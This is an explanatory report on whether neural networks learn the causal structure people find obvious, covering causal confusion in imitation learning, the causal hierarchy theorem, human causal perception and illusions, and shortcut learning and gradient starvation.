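# Whether neural networks learn the causal structure people find obvious, and what follows for generalisation

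## What does it mean for a network to learn a cause that people find obvious?

A neural network is a program that engineers train instead of writing out rule by rule. They supply examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (often billions of them) until its outputs match the examples. The procedure has no built-in information about causes. A network that learns to drive from recordings, for example, receives camera images and the driver's pedal movements. Using any pattern in the images that predicts the pedal movements will lower its error, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with why the driver braked. A person watching the same recordings usually sees the reason immediately. Studying how far networks learn the causes people find obvious involves machine learning, statistics and the psychology of perception. The question matters for safety because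 a network that relies on a pattern unrelated to the cause can look faultless until circumstances change.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a simple example. Engineers train two networks to drive by behavioural cloning, which means training a policy (a rule that turns observations into actions) to predict an expert's action from what the expert could observe. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B has the same design and receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models fit the recordings well, but on the road model B drives properly and model A does not, even though model A receives more information. Model A has learned to brake only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

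The pair of cars is hypothetical. De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated control tasks and Atari games instead. The example is still worth reading closely because it illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary.

A causal graph shows causal structure by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from the pedestrian to the braking and another from the braking to the light. No arrow runs from the light to the braking, but the light still predicts it. The light in any frame of the recording reflects what the driver's foot was doing an instant earlier, and a driver who was braking then is usually still braking, because the pedestrian is still in the road. What happened an instant ago therefore influences both the current light and the current braking. A common cause that makes two variables correlate, although neither causes the other, is called a confounder.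 De Haan and colleagues treat the whole previous moment, both the state of the scene and the driver's action, as the confounder.

Some invented numbers show how strong such a link can be. Take a recording of 1,000 frames in which the driver stops twice, braking for 25 frames each time, and let the light lag the pedal by one frame. The light is on in 50 frames, and in 48 of them the driver is braking. That is what an observer would find. Now suppose a mechanic rewires the lamp and switches it on in frames picked at random. This is an intervention: setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. The driver ignores the lamp and goes on braking in 50 frames out of 1,000. In the notation of causal inference,

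P(brake | light on) = 0.96, but P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.05.

On the graph, do(X) deletes every arrow into X, because X's usual causes no longer control it, and leaves the other arrows alone. Any link that remains between X and another variable must therefore run from X to that variable, and no arrow runs from the lamp to the driver. Anyone who could set the lamp and watch the driver would quickly discover this, as de Haan and colleagues point out, but a recording does not allow that test.

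Causal questions can also concern what would have happened in a case already seen. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about traffic scenes, uses a car going ahead at a green light to distinguish three kinds of question. The association question is what tends to accompany the car's going ahead. The intervention question is what would change if the light turned red. The counterfactual question is whether the car, which did go, would still have gone had the light been red. The benchmark also sorts everything visible in a scene by its causal role. The green light is active, since removing it would change what the car does. A parked car on the shoulder is a distractor. A pedestrian standing by the crossing is dormant, because the pedestrian does not affect the car yet but would by stepping into the road. Good drivers watch dormant pedestrians, so what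 people mean by knowing a cause includes knowing about effects that have not happened.

Standard training uses association alone. Empirical risk minimisation, the usual method, adjusts a model f to make its average error on a fixed data set as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), aᵢ),

where xᵢ is the image in frame i, aᵢ is what the driver did, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. In the invented recording, the rule "brake when the light is on" goes wrong in 4 frames out of 1,000: the first frame of each stop, when the light has yet to come on, and the frame just after each stop, when it has yet to go out. So the rule is right 99.6% of the time. The average gives no extra weight to the first frame of a stop, which is the one that matters. Put the rule in charge of a car and it never brakes at all, because the light comes on only after the brake and the brake only after the light.

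This failure requires a distribution shift, a change between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Data from after the change are called out of distribution. The expert chose the actions during training, but the model chooses them on the road, so the link between the light and braking, which depended on the expert's habits, no longer holds. A spurious correlation is a link like this one, which is real in the training data but breaks when circumstances change. A shortcut is a feature, such as the light, that predicts well in training but is not the one the designers meant the model to use. Causal confusion is a model's reliance on a correlate or an effect as if it were the cause.

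The recording may not determine whether a model should rely on the lamp or the pedestrian. Many different models can fit the same training data equally well and behave differently elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification. Which model a network learns then depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs some bias to generalise beyond its data. A small lamp that always sits in the same corner of the image is plausibly easier to detect than a human figure in any posture and any weather, so a network biased towards easy features would rely on the lamp.

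### Reliance, representation and statement

In the story, model B stops for pedestrians when the dashboard is hidden. To say it has learned that pedestrians make drivers brake can mean several things. Its output may depend on the cause, so that adding or removing the pedestrian, with the rest of the scene held fixed, changes the braking. It may represent the mechanism, with some internal record of where the pedestrian is and how the scene will develop. Or it may be able to state the relation when asked. In a network, reliance, representation and statement can each occur without the others, so it is unsafe to infer one from another, even though we would expect them to come together in a human driver.

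Even a lookup table can have reliance alone. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) imagine a program that predicts the board in noughts and crosses by finding the sequence of moves in a stored list. The moves cause the marks on the board, and the program's output changes correctly whenever the moves change. Yet it is not helpful to credit the program with a model of the game, and it cannot describe one in words.

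Representation is harder to define, but Li and colleagues offer a test. The test splits a network into an early part, which turns the input into internal activity Z, and a late part, which turns Z into the output. Z contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover a simplified description of the world from it (for a robot vacuum cleaner, say, its position on a floor plan). The function has to be simple because a complicated one could work out the description by itself. The description also should not be easy to read from the raw input, because recovering it from Z would then not show that the network had worked it out. The test covers only what Z contains, not what the late part uses. Li and colleagues note that Z could have two portions, one holding a world model and the other supplying everything the late part reads. Such a network would represent the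 cause without relying on it, and if it produced no text, it would make no statement about it either.

To show that a network uses a representation, an experimenter has to change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly. One network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When experimenters held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. Fixing the neuron's value is the do-operation again, applied inside the network. The test covers only the present state of the world, though. A full representation of a mechanism would also include how the state changes when something acts on it, which Li and colleagues leave to later work.

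A real driving model closely resembles the network with two portions. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, which takes in camera images, writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the car. In a simulator, they built pairs of scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the car's lane. A linear readout of the model's visual activity told the two apart almost perfectly, scoring 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples, and in every scene where the obstacle stood 8 to 12 metres ahead. The plan mostly followed the car's own recent motion. On recordings of real driving, removing that history shifted the planned forward movement roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did.

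The model was able to brake. When the researchers steered the path generator with the obstacle's exact position, without changing the model's weights, the 58.1% fell to 14.5%. Reliance on the obstacle is a matter of degree, and the model did rely on it somewhat. In 24 simulated encounters where only braking could prevent a crash, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second, which was too little, and it hit the stopped car in 13 of them. The readout shows that the model registers an obstacle, but not that it represents what happens when a car meets one.

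A program that printed the sentence "drivers brake because of pedestrians" whenever anyone asked would have learned the cause in the sense of statement, but in neither of the other senses. Real models do more than this, but what they write can similarly fail to match what they do. Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle from facing along the lane to standing across it, at a fixed distance of 8 metres. The share of the model's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path grew longer by 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the image, so they treat this as supporting evidence only. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025), an earlier study of driving models, reports a similar result. Removing the written reasoning barely affected the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route made them much worse.

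Across the models that Chembu and colleagues tested, accuracy on questions about causes had no statistical correlation with accuracy in planning a path for an altered scene. They tested only 13 models, ten of them built for driving, so they could have missed a modest correlation. Even the best model answered only 70.6% of the causal questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Outside driving, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven language models and 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but then often failed to apply them, so a correct definition was poor evidence that a model could use the concept. However, the study tested concepts rather than causal relations, and a model that fails to apply a concept may still represent it somewhere.

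### Why the cause looks obvious to a person

People sometimes seem to see causes rather than work them out. In the 1940s the psychologist Albert Michotte showed observers a black square that slid up to a stationary red square and stopped on contact, and the red square then moved off at the same speed. Observers report that the black square knocks the red one away, an impression Michotte called the launching effect. He often relied on himself and two colleagues as observers, so White (2025), in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, reran the work as fourteen experiments on 100 students, with 50 in each. The students rated how far they agreed with descriptions of what they had seen. When the red square moved off without delay, they gave an average rating of 8.54 to the statement that the black square had made it move by bumping into it, and 1.10 to the statement that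 it had moved independently.

The impression depends on both timing and context. A delay of a thirtieth of a second at the moment of contact lowered the launching score to 7.86. The score was only 2.88 when the red square was the last in a row of red squares that had been setting off one after another, even though that display still contains the whole launching event. Michotte had reported that launching vanished at delays of about 150 milliseconds, but the students' ratings stayed near the middle of the scale even at 200. White allows that at such delays the students may have been reporting what they thought rather than what they saw. Infants of about six months respond to launching displays as if they too had the basic impression, which is evidence that it appears early in life.

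A computer program draws both squares, and neither pushes the other. If someone deleted the black square, the red one would still start moving on schedule. The program is a common cause of the two movements, so the display has much the same structure as the brake light. The impression is also poor physics for real objects. By Newton's third law, the squares would exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so it would be just as true that the red square stops the black one, but observers do not report seeing that.

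Other causes look obvious because people have met them before. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such knowledge helps players. The researchers built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and carry it to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players were not told the goal. The researchers then made versions of the game that each hid one kind of familiar information but kept the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route to the goal. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

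| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders worked in an unfamiliar way | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replaced recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textures hid what one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects had misleading looks (coins for enemies, fire for ladders) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
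| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual clues above hidden together | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

The order in which players did things is more informative than their times. Nearly everyone in the original game went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when plain blocks replaced both. Players of the original game knew that keys open doors, so they could use this causal relation before seeing it at work in the game. However, hiding very general facts hurt performance most, such as the fact that things that stand out from the background are worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike. In the hardest version, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

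For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from reward, and gave it a built-in push towards unfamiliar situations. The full game was too large for the agent, so it played a smaller one. Forty people had finished that smaller game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed two minutes and 6,500 presses when new textures removed the familiar cues. The agent took about four million presses with either version. In further versions, removing the meaning of objects, their distinctness or the clues to what one can climb made no significant difference to the agent, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues think the reason is the agent's convolutional network, a design that implicitly treats similar-looking patches of an image alike. If so,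 the design gave the agent one piece of human-like knowledge, as an inductive bias. The averages cover only training runs that succeeded, and the agent had no prior training, unlike a network already trained on large amounts of human text and pictures.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game from the same study, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere on the screen, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much. This fits a review of human generalisation by Thalmann and Schulz (2025), which found that people use background knowledge to decide which features of a task are likely to matter, ignore the rest, and rely on simple rules even when those rules do badly. In one experiment they describe, humans and rats learned to sort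 images into categories that no simple rule could separate. The rats did about as well on new images as they had before, but the humans did much worse.

People can also find a cause where the data contain not even a correlation. In the standard experiment, as Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, describe it, volunteers see a series of patients, some of whom took a made-up drug, and judge whether the drug works. Recovery is equally likely with the drug and without it, and under some conditions people conclude that it works anyway. Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, used a light and an electric shock instead, partly because a drug leads people to expect a benefit. Each of 119 participants watched 32 trials. The light was on in 24 of them, and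 a shock followed in 18. It was off in 8, and a shock followed in 6. The usual measure of association is the difference between the two rates,

ΔP = 18/24 − 6/8 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0,

so the light made no difference. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 100 (definitely causes shock), participants gave it 56.79 on average.

Some of that number comes from the scale, which has no values below zero, so errors can only raise the average. A second group, whose scale ran from −100 for "definitely prevents" to 100, gave an average of 39.29. In a follow-up with equal numbers of every kind of trial, the average on the two-sided scale fell to 17.0. That was still well above zero, even though participants estimated the shock rates almost correctly, at 53.3 in a hundred with the light on and 47.0 with it off. Ng and colleagues suggest that people learn the two rates well enough but combine them incorrectly.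 According to Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, the error is larger when the supposed cause is frequent, particularly when the outcome is frequent too. For example, someone who takes a useless pill every two hours for a pain that comes and goes will see many recoveries shortly after a pill.

A relation can therefore be obvious and false, and when an obvious relation is true, it may look obvious because of knowledge that comes from outside the scene. Someone who watches the driving recording and names the pedestrian as the cause of braking already knows that the pedal switches on the dashboard lamp, that the lamp does not detect what is in the road, and that drivers try hard not to hit people. This knowledge more or less rules out the lamp before the person starts watching. A dataset of images and pedal positions need not contain any of it. A network trained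 from scratch has only that dataset and its own inductive bias, so it can learn to treat the lamp as the cause of braking while still fitting the data correctly.

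## Can a network learn causes from data it only observes?

An obvious remedy for the brake-light mistake is more data. More hours of driving would include more first frames of stops, and perhaps a few broken lamps. Many people expect something similar of large models in general: knowing causes helps prediction, so a big enough network with enough data should end up knowing them. Some AI safety researchers have argued that it need not, however large the data set. They made the argument when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and it has five premises:

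- Developers train large models by empirical risk minimisation on a fixed data set.
- The data leave out some causes of what the model has to predict, so no model can bring its error down to zero.
- Correlates of the missing causes lower the error, so training produces a model that relies on them.
- People will use the model to act as well as to predict, and its own actions will take it into situations where the correlations break.
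- Later training on smaller amounts of data will not remove the reliance.

If all five hold, the model is causally confused in use. The proponents were least sure of the fifth. They thought causal confusion was likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to stop them from understanding those concepts, and even less likely to stop them from being highly competent.

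### Shorts and ice cream

The proponents' example has three variables: whether the sun is out (Z), whether a person wears shorts (X) and whether the person buys ice cream (Y). The model sees the clothing and the purchases but not the weather. Suppose people buy ice cream with probability 0.9 in sun and 0.25 otherwise, whatever they are wearing, and wear shorts with probability 0.8 in sun and 0.1 otherwise. Shorts therefore have no effect on buying ice cream. In a town where the sun is out half the time,

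P(X=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

P(Z=1 | X=1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89,

P(Y=1 | X=1) ≈ 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.25 ≈ 0.83.

Now suppose someone makes everybody wear shorts. The weather stays as it was, so

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575.

The two results differ only in how they weight sunny and dull days. Seeing shorts is evidence of sun, so the observed figure needs the weights P(Z | X=1). Putting shorts on people is not evidence of anything, so the intervention needs the plain weights P(Z). The original statement of the argument uses P(Z) for the observed figure, which is a slip, since that formula gives the effect of the intervention. The conclusion survives, because P(Z=1 | X=1) also changes with the climate:

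| Probability of buying ice cream | Sun half the time | Sun a tenth of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Among people seen in shorts | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Among people seen without shorts | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| If everyone had to wear shorts | 0.575 | 0.315 |
| If nobody could wear shorts | 0.575 | 0.315 |

A model trained on equal numbers of unlabelled records from both towns would predict 0.75 for anyone in shorts. That is too low for the sunny town and too high for the dull one, and more records in the same proportions would only bring the prediction closer to 0.75. Labelling each record with its town would fix the predictions, but would not by itself show whether wearing shorts makes people buy ice cream, because people in shorts would still buy more of it in both towns. Some training methods do use the change between labelled environments as a clue to the cause.

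As a prediction, though, 0.83 is correct. An ice cream seller in the sunny town can decide how much to stock by seeing how many people wear shorts, but giving away shorts would not raise sales. How much this matters therefore depends largely on whether people use predictive models to choose interventions. The problem also arises when a language model only writes text, because each word it produces becomes part of the text it continues from. A model trained on text by knowledgeable authors can treat its own wrong guess, which is an intervention, as an observation of what such an author wrote, and so as evidence about the facts.

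### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result behind the example. It starts from structural causal models, which fully describe how a system produces its data. Each model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model with some probability distribution, and a function for every other variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and the background variables. A fully specified model determines the answer to every question about association, intervention or counterfactuals, the three layers of the hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl identified.

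Usually we have data from only one layer. Bareinboim and colleagues say that a higher layer collapses to a lower one, for a given system, if every model that matches the system on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the systems with any collapse form a set of measure zero, so a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The intervention layer never collapses to the association layer. However complete the observations, some other model fits them exactly but predicts a different effect for some intervention.

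One such rival for the sunny town is a town where the weather makes no difference, 45% of people wear shorts for no particular reason, and putting on shorts raises a person's chance of buying ice cream from 0.37 to 0.83. Its records of clothing and purchases would look just like the sunny town's, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) would be 0.83 instead of 0.575.

The absence of a correlation is not a reliable guide to causes either. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of all patients get a treatment and half recover, but the two are uncorrelated. The treatment may do nothing, but it is equally possible that a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment and never receive it. Treating everyone would then raise the recovery rate from a half to three quarters. In another example, doctors are good at choosing whom to treat, so patients who take a drug survive more often than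 the rest by 43 percentage points, even though giving the drug to everyone would produce a survival rate 15 points lower than giving it to nobody.

Making the network bigger does not solve this. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built structural causal models out of neural networks and proved that these can represent any structural causal model whose variables each take finitely many values, on all three layers of the causal hierarchy. They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still holds for these networks. The right network exists, but it cannot be identified from observations alone because wrong ones fit them equally well.

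The theorem guarantees that data without assumptions leave at least one causal question open, though not necessarily all of them. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of their field's work is to identify modest assumptions that allow causal conclusions from observations. In the ice cream case, if the records included the weather and we knew that the sun, and nothing else, influenced both variables, we could compute 0.575 without running an experiment in which we handed out shorts.

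*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* proves that when a transformer (the network design behind current language models) is trained to forecast several time series, the sensitivity of its outputs to past inputs reveals the causal graph of those series. The proof assumes standard conditions for the graph to be recoverable, and in experiments the recovered graphs improved with more data. *Models with a Cause* has a similar proof for sequences of text tokens, where the order in time helps determine which way the causal arrows point. Conditions like these usually rule out hidden common causes, which are what the safety argument is about. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure*, by Lade, Jasti and colleagues, gives contrary evidence. It compares a sequence model that had seemed to recover causal links merely by learning to predict the next step with control models of matched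 size, and concludes that the model had not discovered causal structure.

### Guessing the weather

Real data usually include more than clothes and purchases. A network that also sees sunglasses, sunscreen or the word "picnic" can infer that the sun was probably out, so critics disputed the premise that important causes are missing from the data. The proponents replied that a network can guess at hidden variables but cannot know which guesses are right without interventions or labels. One critic cited Gregor Mendel, who worked out hidden factors (now called genes) that he could not alter. The proponents answered that Mendel could discover them only by intervening, and he did choose which peas to cross.

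The proponents are right about knowledge, and the hierarchy theorem supports them. For reliance, I think the objection is stronger than they allow. Suppose the records from the sunny town also include a clue that points to sun on 90% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones, and has no other connection with clothing. Without the clue, seeing shorts raised the best prediction by 0.46. With it, shorts raise the prediction by 0.21 when the clue points to sun and by 0.29 when it does not. If the clue is right 99% of the time, these figures fall to about 0.03 and 0.05. Once the context reveals the weather, shorts hardly improve the prediction, so training puts little pressure on the network to use them.

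How far the premise about missing causes holds depends on the data. Hidden variables in real training sets might include the website a passage came from or the memory limits of the machine a program was written for. The critic who suggested these examples thought both would make a model less capable rather than unsafe. The objection doesn't apply to causes that leave no trace in the data.

### Does compression favour the true structure?

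A different objection is to the premise that training makes networks rely on correlates. A model that predicts data well can also be used to store the data in fewer bits, so better prediction is better compression. On this view, spurious patterns are numerous and shallow, and they do little to compress the data. As models improve, fewer explanations compress the data well enough, and the true causal structure is always one of them.

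The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) uses this measure to define independence between causal mechanisms. Two mechanisms are independent if the shortest description of one does not help to shorten the description of the other. For example, how sun affects clothing would be independent of how sun affects appetite. If nature's mechanisms are independent in this sense, a description organised by mechanism should contain no repetition.

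Whether the true description is also the shortest depends on where the data come from. We can roughly measure the length of each account of the ice cream records by counting the numbers it needs. The false account, that shorts cause ice cream purchases, needs three: how common shorts are, and the chance of a purchase with and without them. The true account, that sun causes both, needs five: how common sun is, and the chances of shorts and of a purchase in each kind of weather. For one town, the false account is shorter. But each additional town adds three numbers to the false account, since all three change with the climate, and only one to the true account, for how common sun is there. Both accounts need six numbers for two towns, and for three towns the true account is shorter, with seven numbers against nine.

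In *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) show how causal structure can emerge from compressing data from several environments, even when the usual conditions for identifying causes fail and the learner isn't told which variables changed. They hypothesise that something similar may happen in large language models. However, they use a new definition of causality for these cases, so the structure that emerges may not be causal in the sense used in this report.

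The proponents of the safety argument called the compression view speculative but didn't dismiss it. The view weakens their third premise for varied data, as long as the learner can tell roughly which records belong together. If the records from all the towns are mixed together, three numbers describe the mixture and the false account is again the shorter one. Web text probably keeps much of this grouping, since a document usually contains many clues to its origin.

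Even a network that learned the true causal structure would still predict 0.83 when it sees shorts, because that is the correct prediction when the weather is hidden. One critic expected large models to learn both the causal account and the correlations, and to remain unsure, as people do, about which correlations are real. The risk would then be using the observed figure for a decision that depends on the effect of an intervention.

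### Text that records experiments

The data discussed so far record what happened when nobody interfered. But much of what people write contains reports of experiments, direct statements of cause, such as "the moon causes the tides", or general advice, such as not to mistake correlation for causation. Critics pointed out that people also get most of their causal knowledge from reading, and that few have run a controlled trial. Another commenter disagreed, since babies spend years experimenting by dropping things and testing their parents' limits.

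The proponents conceded part of this. They thought it highly plausible that models would learn to talk about causes as people do, and agreed that this takes some causal reasoning. But they doubted that the ability would be robust, and doubted even more that a model would use what it had read in its own internal reasoning. They asked for a demonstration that networks take in explicitly stated knowledge and act on it.

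*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment purely by imitating recorded experiments. The first environment had five variables, A to E, linked by a causal graph that changed in every episode. An expert set each variable in turn and watched what happened. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The researchers trained a network by behavioural cloning on these recordings, so it never acted during training.

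The training graphs also left out any influence of D on E, even an indirect one, though a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent could have learned from its training data that changing D never affects E, but it still ran its experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched rules based on correlations or simple rules such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value of E. At test time it needed to intervene, not just observe. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that set of five was new to it.

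The agent used fixed data to learn a method for finding causes, then found the causes themselves later by acting. The setting also made imitation easier, because the recordings contained many interventions and the expert's decisions depended on results that the learner could also see. Recordings of ordinary driving have neither advantage. For example, drivers don't intervene on a dashboard lamp by rewiring it during a normal trip.

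In a second environment, agents learned and generalised more readily when they also had to predict explanations during training. The agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these dimensions, but it wasn't told which dimension counted. It had three trials with a wand that could change an object's features, and then had to choose without it. The explanations were short and in English, for instance that the dimension that counted was shape and that this object was uniquely square.

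Lampinen and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on the brake light example. In their training data, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so no amount of data could show which of these mattered. They then tested agents on scenes where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Explanations have this effect whether or not they are true, so a network trained on text could pick up the writers' mistakes in the same way.

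The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of the object game, described in words, in which the correct dimension was always one of the same two. It could then solve games in which the third dimension was correct, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar dimensions, so the result is evidence only of what the model could do with good prompting.

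Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues reply that data a system receives passively need not be observational. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental when someone only reads them. This seems right to me, and it is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, since data about interventions already belong to the second layer of the hierarchy.

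### Later evidence, and learning by acting

In Lampinen's experiments the agent could still act at test time. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) studied a model that could not act even then. They generated text in a made-up language about 59,049 small causal systems, each with four variables, and trained a transformer to predict the next token. Some strings gave noisy measurements of a system after zero, one or two interventions, and others gave worked answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 of the systems, the transformer was trained only on the measurement strings.

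The network answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems, whose worked answers it had not seen, with an average error of 0.016, against 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. Its error was almost the same, 0.017, for systems whose worked answers it had seen. So it must have worked out each system from the measurements, using a method of inference it had learned on the others, rather than memorising answers.

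The researchers also used a linear readout to recover some of a system's causal weights from the network's activity. The readout was almost perfect for one weight but right only about half the time for the hardest, where guessing would be right a third of the time. In the example they show, they altered the activity so that the readout reported a link that had been absent, and the network's answers changed to match the altered system. This is evidence that the network represented the causal structure and relied on it to answer. However, every system had the same simple linear form, and the network had seen tens of thousands of them with solutions. Real text is much less orderly, so whether language models trained on it judge everyday causes well has to be tested separately.

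The remaining premise is that later training will not help. The proponents worried that further training by the same method, on fresh data, would just teach a model the new correlations. Training on the results of the model's own actions is different, because those actions are interventions. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* argues that predicting a static data set teaches a model P(X | Y), while acting well requires P(X | do(A)), where A is the model's action. It therefore forecasts that laboratories will gain by training models on the models' interactions with users and the world. Lampinen and colleagues also expect active training to give more robust causal strategies than imitation alone, and they note that many deployed language models already get some active training through feedback from people.

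In the ice cream case, active training would work quickly. If a model predicted 83 purchases from every hundred people it put in shorts, the actual number would be about 58, and the error would be clear after one or two hundred people. A driving model could learn about the dashboard lamp the same way, but it would have to do so on the road, where the proponents also worry that a model's own action can cause a disaster before anyone has time to retrain it.

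## Why does training settle on features that people would ignore?

When a cause and a correlate both predict the label, a network often relies on the one that people would ignore. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classic cases come from image classifiers of the late 2010s. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks that learned to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified objects by texture, whereas people usually go by shape. Most ImageNet pictures of the tench, a fish, also show someone holding it, so a network can use the person to identify the fish.

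It is hard to learn much about why networks take shortcuts from photographs like these, because nobody knows exactly how well each feature predicts the label. Researchers who want an explanation usually build datasets in which they control how predictive each feature is.

### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) gave pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but reversed the colour for 20% of the digits in one training set and 10% in the other. With the two training sets combined in equal numbers, shape agreed with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. In the test set, colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

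The digit influences the label, and colour is an effect of the label, much as the dashboard light is an effect of braking. These percentages determine the best a network could do with each feature. The penalty is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

| What the network uses | Training accuracy | Average training penalty | Test accuracy |
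| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither feature | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Shape only | 75% | 0.562 | 75% |
| Colour only | 85% | 0.423 | 10% |
| Both | 85% | 0.354 | 10% |

When shape and colour disagree in training, colour predicts the label correctly 65% of the time. A network that minimises its average penalty should therefore follow colour in every disagreement and use shape only to adjust its confidence. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way came close to this, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. A network given only grey digits scored 73.0% in the test.

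The training worked by its own criterion, because colour was the better predictor. The only sign of a problem was that colour's reliability differed between the two training sets. Ordinary training pools the sets and so loses this information. Invariance training, the remedy this task was designed to test, tries to use it.

### Gradient starvation

Learning shape also helps a network less if it already uses colour. In the table, learning shape lowers the penalty by 0.131 if it comes first, but by only 0.068 if it comes after colour. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the effect this has on training.

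Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how fast the penalty changes as that weight changes. Let m be the network's output for one picture, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. The penalty is log(1 + e^(−m)), and it falls as m rises at the rate

1/(1 + e^m).

When a network is trained with logistic loss to choose between two labels, the gradient from each picture is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the other. At the start of training, m is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. Suppose that colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, but the network learns colour faster. By the time colour alone has raised m to 4, the factor has fallen to 0.018. The gradient for learning shape from that picture is then about 28 times weaker than it was at the start, even though shape still predicts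 the label perfectly. Only pictures that the network would misclassify by colour would still provide a strong gradient, and there are none here because colour predicts every label.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for very wide networks with two interacting features: the stronger one feature is, the less the trained network responds to the other. They also trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network used both axes when the classes overlapped slightly from left to right, but ignored the vertical axis when a small shift opened a narrow horizontal gap between them. Neither longer training nor the standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

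They illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in each game with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training doesn't push it to learn chess. They think the problem is that the network learns nothing more, and that learning the arrows is harmless in itself.

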